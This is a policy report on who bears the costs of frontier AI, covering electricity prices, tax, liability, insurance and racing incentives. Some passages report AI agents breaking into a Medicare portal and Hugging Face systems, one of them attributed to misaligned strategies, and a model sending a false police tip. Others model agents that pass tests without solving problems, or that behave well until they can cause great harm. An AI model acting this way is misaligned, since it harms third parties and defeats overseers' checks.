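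*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, in Market Business News, summarises a working paper by Rana, Kaps and Netessine that covers 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. Data centres added 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to household prices, about 4 per cent of the total rise, or $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The researchers found a clear increase only from data centres that rent out space to others, not from those owned by the largest technology companies.

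All these effects are small, and local differences could explain why their signs differ. In Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, two analysts from the consultancy Brattle discuss their model of a 500-megawatt customer joining a 3,000-megawatt utility. Other customers' rates fell by about 6 per cent in the most favourable scenario and rose by about 9 per cent in the least favourable. The result depended mainly on spare capacity, whether the new customer used as much power as it had promised, and the rules about what it had to pay.

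Spare capacity seems to have run short around 2025, at least in PJM. Household electricity prices in Virginia rose at about the average rate up to 2024, although data centres use more than a fifth of the state's power. Those prices rose by more than 13 per cent in the year to mid-2026, Fortune reports. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result. Data centres are not the only cause. A Columbia University review, supported by Google's charitable arm and described in T&D World's *Columbia Study*, puts more weight on ageing equipment, fuel prices and protection against extreme weather.

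Researchers at Cornell University studied who paid for new equipment on four large American grids in 2025. They found that data centres caused $8.25 billion of the spending and paid 38 per cent of it, leaving $5.13 billion to other customers. Kantra explains in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that utilities often divide the cost of new lines according to past consumption, and data centres that have not yet opened have no past consumption.

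According to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*, households caused less than $3.5 billion of the spending but were billed more than $16 billion. Data centres' unpaid costs would explain only about two fifths of that gap of about $12.5 billion, even if households had paid them all.

The people who pay these costs often don't use AI. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest increases in the Cornell study and some of the lowest reported use of generative AI. Customers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania help pay for lines that serve data centres in Virginia.

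Nobody has a reliable national total of these costs. Ari Peskoe of Harvard told NPR that confidentiality agreements hide much of what individual data centres pay. Data centres also run cloud storage, video and banking, so AI accounts for only part of the cost, and the frontier companies for even less.

### Ohio's 85 per cent rule

In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to set special terms for data centres. New large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. Under AEP Ohio's published terms, a project has up to four years to reach full size, starting from at least half, and is then bound by the contract for eight more.

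The rule protects other customers if AEP Ohio builds lines for data centres that turn out smaller than planned or close early. It exempts existing data centres, and it would not have prevented the $27 increase, which came from the regional price of generation. To address that price, Monitoring Analytics has proposed a separate auction in which data centres would pay for their own capacity.

After the rule took effect, data centres' requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak, to 5.6 gigawatts. The utility told E&E News (*Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*) that the rule was separating real projects from speculative ones. If so, it has already saved customers from paying for unneeded lines. Some real projects may also have gone to states with weaker rules.

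Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed a different settlement. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents households, argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the settlement would have shifted more costs onto residents. Manufacturers are challenging the rule in the Ohio Supreme Court because it singles out one industry, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

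Elsewhere the companies have mostly made promises. In March 2026, seven of them signed a White House pledge to cover the cost of the new generation and grid upgrades their data centres need. They could easily afford it. LeFlore estimates the 2026 AI infrastructure spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at around $725 billion, and the $5.13 billion that data centres left other customers to pay is less than 1 per cent of that.

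### Virginia's tax break and its new tax

Many states attract data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a summary of the state audit commission's findings by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Each dollar the state gave up brought back about 48 cents in other state revenue, so the net loss was about $480 million. That estimate depends on how many data centres would have come without the exemption, which nobody can observe.

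Local governments can do much better than the state. Loudoun County has about 250 data centres, which pay almost half of all its property taxes. Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) reports that this has cut the residential property tax rate by nearly 40 per cent. A homeowner there may save money overall even with a higher electricity bill. A family in a county without data centres shares the state's loss but gets no such tax cut.

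The Cornell researchers estimate that Virginia's incentives generated $2 of income for workers for each dollar spent, compared with $180 in California. Virginia collects only a small part of that $2 in tax, so it does not recover the dollar it spent.

Virginia's legislators considered abolishing the exemption in 2026 but instead kept it and taxed the electricity that data centres use. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until July 2028. A 100-megawatt data centre running around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. The tax also covers power that operators generate themselves, so they cannot avoid it by installing their own turbines.

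The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) lets the state keep at most $600 million a year. After administrative costs, the rest goes back to data center operators in proportion to what they paid. Operators reach the cap when they use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used twice that much, the net rate would be about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, so the incentive to save power weakens as the industry grows. The $600 million goes into the state's general budget, with none reserved for electricity customers.

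### Cyberattacks and clean-up

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, a rate of about 1,600 a month. The spring rate was fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

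These warnings and counts cannot be added up into a sum of money. Some of the attacks would have happened without AI. The British agency found that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But good security costs money, and a small hospital or town council may have to choose between paying for it and risking an expensive repair. The only easily visible part of this cost is in public budgets, such as Britain's £415 million package for AI security.

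AI companies' own systems have also caused trouble for public bodies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The government only learned of the breach in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

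The known damage was small in both cases. The remaining cost is mostly the time officials spent finding out what had happened, and public bodies rarely publish figures for that. A government can ask OpenAI or Anthropic to pay for that time, but there is usually nobody to bill when a criminal uses a free model.

### What one replaced salary does to public revenue

Most American federal revenue depends on people having jobs. Payroll taxes supply about 36 per cent of it and individual income taxes about 49 per cent. Roughly four fifths of the income tax comes from wages and retirement income, so *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts labour's contribution at about three quarters of federal revenue. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council.

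An unmarried employee who earns $100,000 a year and has no children owes about $13,200 in federal income tax, and the employee and employer together pay $15,300 in payroll tax. If an AI service did the job for $20,000 a year, the company would save $87,650, including its half of the payroll tax. The government's loss would depend on what happened to the worker and to the saving.

| What happens | Federal tax a year |
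| --- | --- |
| The employee keeps the job | $28,500 |
| The employee finds no other work and the company keeps the saving as profit | $18,400 |
| The employee finds no other work and the company pays out the profit to shareholders who owe 15 per cent on dividends | $28,800 |
| The employee finds no other work and the company cuts its prices by the full saving | Nothing at first |
| The employee finds a job at $70,000 and the company keeps the saving as profit | $35,700 |

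The company pays 21 per cent tax on its extra profit, which replaces about two thirds of the lost revenue. Tax on shareholders could replace the rest, but only if the company pays out the profit and the shareholders owe tax on it. Companies keep much of their profit or use it to buy back shares. Pension funds and charities generally pay no tax on dividends, and people whose shares have risen owe no tax on the gain until they sell.

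The government does worst in the case where customers do best, because the United States has no federal sales tax and lower prices bring in no revenue until customers spend the savings on something else. The table leaves out tax on the $20,000 because AI companies that lose money owe little tax on profits, although their staff and suppliers do pay tax. It also leaves out unemployment benefits.

If the worker soon finds another job, the government gains revenue overall, even if the new salary is lower. The loss therefore depends on how many people stay out of work, and so far it is modest. If all 1.5 million missing office jobs had paid $100,000 and nothing had replaced the tax on them, the federal government would be losing about $43 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of its revenue. The true loss is probably much smaller, because AI accounts for only some of the missing jobs and many of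 the people who would have held them are working elsewhere.

AI also brings in tax revenue. American law taxes restricted stock units as pay when employees receive the shares. Anthropic's units were worth about $85 billion at the offer price, and if every recipient were an American paying the top rate of 37 per cent, they would owe more than $31 billion in income tax. The government collects that money only once, but it loses the tax on a salary that is no longer paid every year.

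## Who would bear the loss if an AI company failed or caused a disaster?

The public could lose far more if a frontier AI company caused a disaster or went bankrupt than it loses through higher electricity bills and lost payroll tax. After a disaster, victims bear any losses they cannot recover from the company. A bankruptcy hurts the company's investors first, and the public loses only if the damage spreads beyond them.

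### What victims could recover

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but they do not have to pay its debts. Somebody with $1,000 of Anthropic shares can lose at most $1,000, however many people the company harms. Without this rule, few people would buy shares in companies they cannot control. The rule also protects Amazon and Google. If Anthropic failed, they would lose their holdings in it, but victims could not claim Amazon's warehouses unless Amazon itself had done something wrong.

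Owners also normally keep money they have already received from selling shares. The $280 million that each Anthropic founder got in the offering came from the buyers of the shares, so the founders would keep it if the company later went bankrupt. But limited liability protects people only as owners, so an executive who personally caused harm by breaking the law might still have to pay.

A company that could cause more damage than it could pay for is judgment-proof. Its victims bear the losses it cannot cover. The company also has less reason to be careful, because it would lose the same amount in a lawsuit whether the damage equals its assets or is ten times as large. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

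Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage. If the victims could sell the company for its full value, they would recover 20 cents for each dollar they lost. In practice they would get less, because most of the company's value came from expected future profits, and after a disaster customers leave and the government may shut the model down.

If the company's remaining assets are worth $250 billion, lenders with a claim on particular buildings or chips are paid first and take $50 billion. The victims share the other $200 billion with ordinary creditors, including cloud companies that claim $300 billion for broken contracts. Claims on that $200 billion total $5.3 trillion, so each claimant gets just under 4 cents on the dollar. The victims receive about $189 billion and bear the remaining $4.8 trillion themselves.

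Victims could recover more if the company survived. A court can let a bankrupt company keep operating and give its creditors shares. When the California utility PG&E went bankrupt over wildfires, it promised victims $13.5 billion, about half of it in shares. An AI company might find it harder to survive, because its customers can switch to a rival within a day, whereas PG&E's customers had to keep buying electricity.

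### Proving that the company caused the harm

Victims get nothing until they show that the company is legally responsible. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, they must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Causation is especially hard to prove when a third party misused the model.

If a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal would have succeeded with another model or without one, and that the deliberate crime relieves the developer of responsibility. The hospital can reply that the developer must have foreseen the crime because it built filters to stop crimes of this kind. The developer holds the best evidence, the record of what the criminal typed. If the criminal ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no record.

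American civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a developer can avoid liability even when its model certainly caused harm. Suppose there are 1,000 attempted attacks on hospitals, of which 100 would have succeeded without AI and 150 succeed with it. The model caused 50 of the successful attacks, but nobody can tell which. The chance that the model made the difference is one in three for each hospital that was successfully attacked, so every hospital loses its case. In 1980 the California Supreme Court addressed a similar problem by letting victims of a harmful drug who could not identify its manufacturer recover damages from several manufacturers, in proportion to their market shares. It is unknown whether courts would do this for AI.

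It is easier to prove that a model caused harm when it acted by itself. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes how OpenAI's own agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in. Such cases raise the question of whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. According to the firm, one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An injured outsider never agreed to those terms and can still sue the developer. But if a contract also requires the customer to cover the developer's costs, the loss may fall on a business with far less money.

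Proposals differ on how much of the loss developers should bear. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability, and it would let victims sue up to six years after discovering their injury. By contrast, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report.

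The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing. A separate EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

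### What insurers cover

Insurance could increase the amount a company can pay. It works best for losses that affect a few customers at a time. If 10,000 houses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year, about ten will burn, and all the owners' premiums will cover the losses. But a flaw in an AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

Insurers are excluding AI risks from general policies and selling separate cover for them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional generative AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. A business whose policy contains one must pay its own costs if it is sued over what its chatbot produced. Armilla, a specialist insurer, began in 2025 to sell policies through the Lloyd's market in London that pay when an AI tool performs badly.

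National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI insurance with the history of cyberattack insurance. Insurers first covered cyberattacks unintentionally, then excluded them, and later sold dedicated policies. If AI follows the same path, ordinary mistakes will become insurable, but the losses from a catastrophe would be too large. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had a little over $700 billion in capital in 2025. All of it would cover about a seventh of a $5 trillion loss, leaving nothing for other disasters such as hurricanes.

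Anthropic warns in its prospectus that after a catastrophe, no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to provide enough cover. It also says it may be unable to insure some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all. In its summary of risks, it adds that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports.

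Companies have a legal motive to list every danger they can think of, because disclosure protects them if shareholders sue later. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the IPO scholar Jay Ritter notes that long lists are common. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, but better evidence about insurance, since Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it. OpenAI's cover also seems small. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower.

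A government could make insurance compulsory, or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both can improve companies' decisions but have drawbacks. Asset requirements may keep out small firms that would have done more good than harm. Insurance makes companies more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are and charge accordingly, but less careful if it can't. Few insurers today could judge the safety of a frontier model, and no insurer could sell a $5 trillion policy.

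### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for that risk before such a disaster happens. When a model causes a small harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the larger risk.

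Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $50 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million. The company would pay at most $1 trillion if the disaster happened, so its expected cost is only $10 million. Suppose also that a model this dangerous causes a near miss one time in ten. If the court charges $4.9 billion for each near miss, the company expects to pay another $490 million, which brings its total expected cost to $500 million. It then has reason to spend up to $500 million on removing the danger, rather than up to $10 million.

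Weil also wants courts to apply strict liability. In Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it*, he argues that the law should treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where whoever does it pays for the harm even if they took care.

The proposal depends on near misses, and Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that liability can deter large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones are associated with them. In the example, if only one such model in 10,000 caused a near miss, the court would have to order the company to pay $4.9 trillion, which it could not do. An AI that behaved well until it could do great damage might cause no near misses first.

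Developers might also hide small incidents, or prevent them without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges the second problem and wants the formula to give most weight to harms that developers can reduce only by also reducing the larger risk. Preventing concealment would require a duty to report incidents.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If the judge put it at 1 in 10,000, the charge in the example would rise from $4.9 billion to $49 billion, and experts often disagree by more than a factor of ten. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's own loss would rarely be acceptable. If the near miss cost a hospital $100 million, a $4.9 billion award would be 49 times its loss. Congress could perhaps avoid this limit by creating a civil penalty instead.

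Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give lawsuits a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on others. But a lawsuit can take years, and developers now release new models every few months.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading companies have disclosed caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The Hugging Face break-in did limited harm, but OpenAI attributed it to models choosing misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Under Weil's rule, a court hearing a case over the break-in would ask how much worse the same behaviour could have been.

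### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a draft American law, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company whose agent broke into a hospital's computers could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to do it. The rule probably would not apply if a criminal had ordered the attack, because the model would then have done what its user intended.

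The bill comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the outline as a minimum that states could exceed. The bill was still a discussion draft on 4 December. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the liability rule might not apply until the middle of 2028.

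A draft proposal by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want both the builders and the business users of agents to face civil and criminal liability when agents hack other systems. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

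Liability rules would decide who owes the money, but they would not ensure that the company could pay it. The owner of an AI system that did $1 billion of damage could pay in full. For much larger losses, a government would also need a way to collect money from the whole industry, as the United States has for nuclear accidents and oil spills.

### How a financial collapse could reach the public

An AI company can also fail by running out of money, without directly harming anyone. Its shareholders lose first, then the companies that expected its payments. Anthropic's commitments of roughly $900 billion are mostly promises to rent or buy computing. Google and Amazon could survive without that income, but a smaller data centre company that borrowed money relying on such a promise might not.

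Suppose that company spends $10 billion on a data centre, $2 billion of it from its owners and $8 billion from lenders who count on the rent. The AI company then fails, the next tenant pays half as much, and the data centre's value falls to $5 billion. The owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. Such loans can be much larger, like the roughly $27 billion that a venture between Meta and the fund manager Blue Owl borrowed in 2025 for a single site in Louisiana. The lenders on these projects include insurers and investment funds that manage other people's retirement savings. Public pension funds would also lose money on their AI shares, and taxpayers would have to make up much of the shortfall.

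The wider economy would suffer even if every lender got its money back. The $725 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 equals about 2.3 per cent of American GDP. If they halved that spending, suppliers would lose more than $360 billion of orders a year. Chip factories in Asia would bear part of that loss, but American electricians and builders would lose work too.

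People also spend less when their shares fall. Economists' estimates vary, but centre on about 3 cents less spending a year for each dollar of lost wealth. At that rate, if American households lost $10 trillion, they would spend about $300 billion less a year, or nearly 1 per cent of GDP. The richest tenth would bear almost nine tenths of the loss in share value, but the fall in spending would also put some waiters and shop assistants who never owned a share out of work.

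### The argument over a government backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company wanted banks, private investors and perhaps government to help pay for its computing. She spoke of a government "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing easier. By then OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, and its annual revenue was around $20 billion.

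A government guarantee on a company's loans has value even if nobody ever uses it. If a company pays 9 per cent interest on $100 billion of loans and a guarantee lowers the rate to 5 per cent, the company saves $4 billion a year. Lenders charged the higher rate to cover the risk of default, and taxpayers would now carry that risk without being paid for it.

Critics accused OpenAI of preparing for a bailout, and within hours Friar wrote that the company was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions, and that other companies would carry on if OpenAI failed. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the United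 States had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed.

OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other help. In a letter to the White House in late October, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and AI servers. Altman also said that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for American chip factories with the government, but that these were a separate matter. A tax credit uses public money to lower an AI company's costs, but unlike a bailout, it leaves investors to bear the loss if the company fails.

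In a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, Scherer argues that the AI boom increasingly looks like a speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailouts. Governments are under great pressure to act quickly during a crash, and by then hospitals, banks and the armed forces may depend on the failing company's models. A government that had planned ahead could pay to keep those services running for a few months and still let the shareholders lose everything. Without a plan, the quickest way to keep them running might be to rescue the company, which would also protect its shareholders.

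### How much investors would absorb

There is a good case that the public would escape most of the cost of a financial failure. Anthropic has raised money mainly by selling shares, and shareholders have no right to get their money back. Its stock market value could fall from $1.1 trillion to nothing without the company missing a loan payment. The banks of 2008, by contrast, had borrowed nearly all the money they invested.

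Anthropic should also have roughly $250 billion in cash after the offering and the private sale. Even with no revenue, that would cover the $71 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026 more than three times over. OpenAI is more likely to fail because its losses are much larger.

Past technology crashes offer some reassurance. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American stock index, lost more than three quarters of its value. The recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, and the government did not have to rescue the internet companies. But American unemployment rose from about 4 to about 6 per cent, so people who had owned no internet shares also bore some of the loss. In a smaller test in the autumn of 2026, Nvidia lost almost half its value in six weeks, but Anthropic still raised a record sum the day before Nvidia's low.

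The argument is weaker for data centres than for the AI companies themselves, because data centre owners borrow much more. If the losses stay with shareholders, the public cost is a milder recession and higher pension contributions. If lenders also fail, the cost could be much larger. That risk depends on how much they have lent against AI companies' promises, and much of this lending is by private funds that publish little about their loans.

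### Losses that nobody could repay

After a financial collapse, almost everyone is still alive, and a government can tax those who gained to help those who lost. No law can make up for some of the losses from a disaster. A court can order a company to pay a dead person's family, but it cannot compensate the person who died. People not yet born have no claim in court for the loss of the world they would have had.

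If a disaster killed millions of people, a government would probably pay the survivors, and much of the money would come from the survivors' own taxes. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, about nine times the value of Anthropic's issued shares at the offer price.

The worst case is a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the institutions that settle debts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", AP reports, though that phrase covers much more than extinction. Even a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death is an expected loss of $34 trillion for Americans alone. A legal claim for that loss would be worthless because no victim, company or court would remain, so a company can pay for the risk only before the disaster happens.

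## Do companies take more risk because others share the loss?

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could release its next model sooner. Doing so would earn it $10 billion and give its users a benefit worth $40 billion, but would also add a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That is less than the $10 billion it would earn, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, twice the combined gain, so society would be better off if the company waited.

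If the users' gain is instead $150 billion, the company faces the same choice and goes ahead again. This time society should want it to, because the combined gain of $160 billion is larger than the expected loss.

The company earns $10 billion in both cases, so its profit alone does not prove that it is taking too much risk. The company ignores both the $99 billion of expected loss that falls on other people (the hazard externality) and the gain to users. Its incentive to move fast is too strong if the ignored loss is larger than the ignored gain, and too weak if it is smaller. If moving faster earned the company nothing and gave users $150 billion, it would wait, and society would miss a net gain of $50 billion.

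Either figure for the users' gain could be realistic. Only the benefit of getting the model sooner counts, since users would eventually get it anyway. American users' surplus from chatbots is about $172 billion a year, so even a new model that doubled it would give them only $43 billion by arriving three months early. But if the model led to a medicine that saves 100,000 lives a year, getting the medicine three months sooner would save 25,000 lives, worth $250 billion at the $10 million per life that American agencies use.

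### Li Gan's model of three racing companies

A company may also hurry to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this motive from the hazard externality by modelling three companies that each choose how fast to go.

The model covers the same period as Gan's work on safety spending, from when AI automates programmers to when it outperforms top human experts. Safety research again gets 5 per cent of each company's computing, and the company chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. A company that spends half its computing on capability research takes 18 months to get through this period. Halving that share adds only about four months, partly because computing doubles every six months, so a slower company has more computing at each stage.

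The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month, if none has happened yet. Keeping a dangerous model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every advance. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts all later hazard by about 64 per cent. Waiting therefore means more months of exposure but also more safety knowledge by the time the most dangerous models arrive. Gan takes the total risk at full speed, 75 per cent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If all three companies delayed by a month, that risk would fall to about 73 per cent.

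A catastrophe wipes out the value of all three companies. Otherwise, half the industry's value goes to whichever company becomes the commercial leader, and arriving early improves the odds of becoming the leader. If all three arrive together, each has a one in three chance, but a company that arrives a year before the other two has a 55 per cent chance.

Suppose first that all three agree to wait a month. Each loses about 0.25 per cent of its value, because money that comes later is worth less. Nobody's odds of winning the prize change, so waiting is worthwhile if the month lowers the total hazard by more than 0.25 per cent.

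A company that waits alone loses the same 0.25 per cent and another 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning, or 2.75 per cent in all. Its delay also removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, because the other two companies keep going. Waiting alone is therefore worthwhile only if a month's joint delay would lower the hazard by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the threshold under an agreement.

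The table shows the outcomes when Gan removes the prize, the hazard externality or both. Under the common rule, all three companies have the same research share, set to maximise their combined value. The 37-month figure comes from putting a 3.1 per cent research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
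| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize explains 65 per cent of the gap between 75 and 6 per cent, averaged over the two orders of calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, while removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other.

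When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, so the hazard externality explains more than half. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, the companies would race at least this hard even with no prize for arriving early. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, and at that level the sharing of the loss and ordinary impatience would be enough to explain the speed.

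However, only rival companies share the loss in Gan's model. Each of the three companies ignores two thirds of the damage it does to the industry, whereas the $1 trillion company that could cause $100 trillion of damage ignores 99 per cent of it.

### What Gan's numbers depend on

The 75 per cent risk, the 18 months and the 50 per cent research share are all assumptions. Gan worked out how much an early arrival would have to matter for companies to choose that share, so the model does not show that real companies hurry because of a prize. Their leaders may think the risk is far below 75 per cent, and a company that puts it at 5 per cent would hurry just as much without a prize.

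The common rule is also best only for the companies. It leaves out everyone else's deaths and losses, which would justify going even more slowly, and customers' gains from getting better AI sooner, which would justify going faster. So 69 months is not an estimate of how long society should take. If the rule could delay AI by at most a year, the best version would take 30 months and still carry a 47 per cent risk.

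When Gan raises every company's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing, the companies put the other 75 per cent into capability research and serve no customers. The risk falls only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited speed. Real companies could not give up all their customers because they need revenue, but companies in the model earn nothing from customers before the end. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that audits like those in the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, would slow a race.

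One company's restraint achieves about a quarter as much as a common rule. If one of the three companies slowed to the level of the rule, its rivals would cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would be 57 per cent. The risk is 53 per cent when two companies race and 81 per cent when four do, because each extra rival gives a company more to gain by getting ahead.

More rivals also make matters worse in other models, but the models differ on when companies can restrain themselves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, which Gan does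 not. Firms with equally advanced AI can then pause together without an outside rule while their AI is only a little ahead of safety research, but they race once that gap is large. Joint restraint is easier to sustain if the firms take any part of society's losses into account.

### Gabor Pinter's model of AI investment

Gan models companies that decide how fast to develop AI, while *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), written at the Bank for International Settlements, studies the businesses that install AI. Its model has no race, so any excess comes from costs that investors leave out.

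Each business buys computing capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent spends part of it on useful work and diverts the rest to something the owner does not want, such as passing tests without solving the problem. As agents divert more capacity in total, a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output becomes more likely. Each business is too small to change that probability noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution.

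Rising wages add to the problem. When all businesses install more AI, they want more workers to work alongside it, which raises wages. Useful work then earns less profit, so agents have less reason to do it and divert more. An individual owner doesn't see this because one purchase does not move wages. In Pinter's numerical example, businesses install about 16 per cent more AI than would be best for people overall.

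The result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and agents that make consumer devices divert almost none. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful software work then becomes more profitable, so the software agents do more of it and total diversion falls. The device makers receive none of this benefit, so they install too little AI.

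A charge on AI capacity can therefore help or hurt. In this example, a small charge on the software industry makes people better off, while the same charge on device makers makes people worse off. Charging both helps on balance, as it did in all 27 variations Pinter tried. But the gain is tiny, with a charge of 10 per cent of the average cost of an extra unit of capacity worth as much as a 0.047 per cent rise in consumption.

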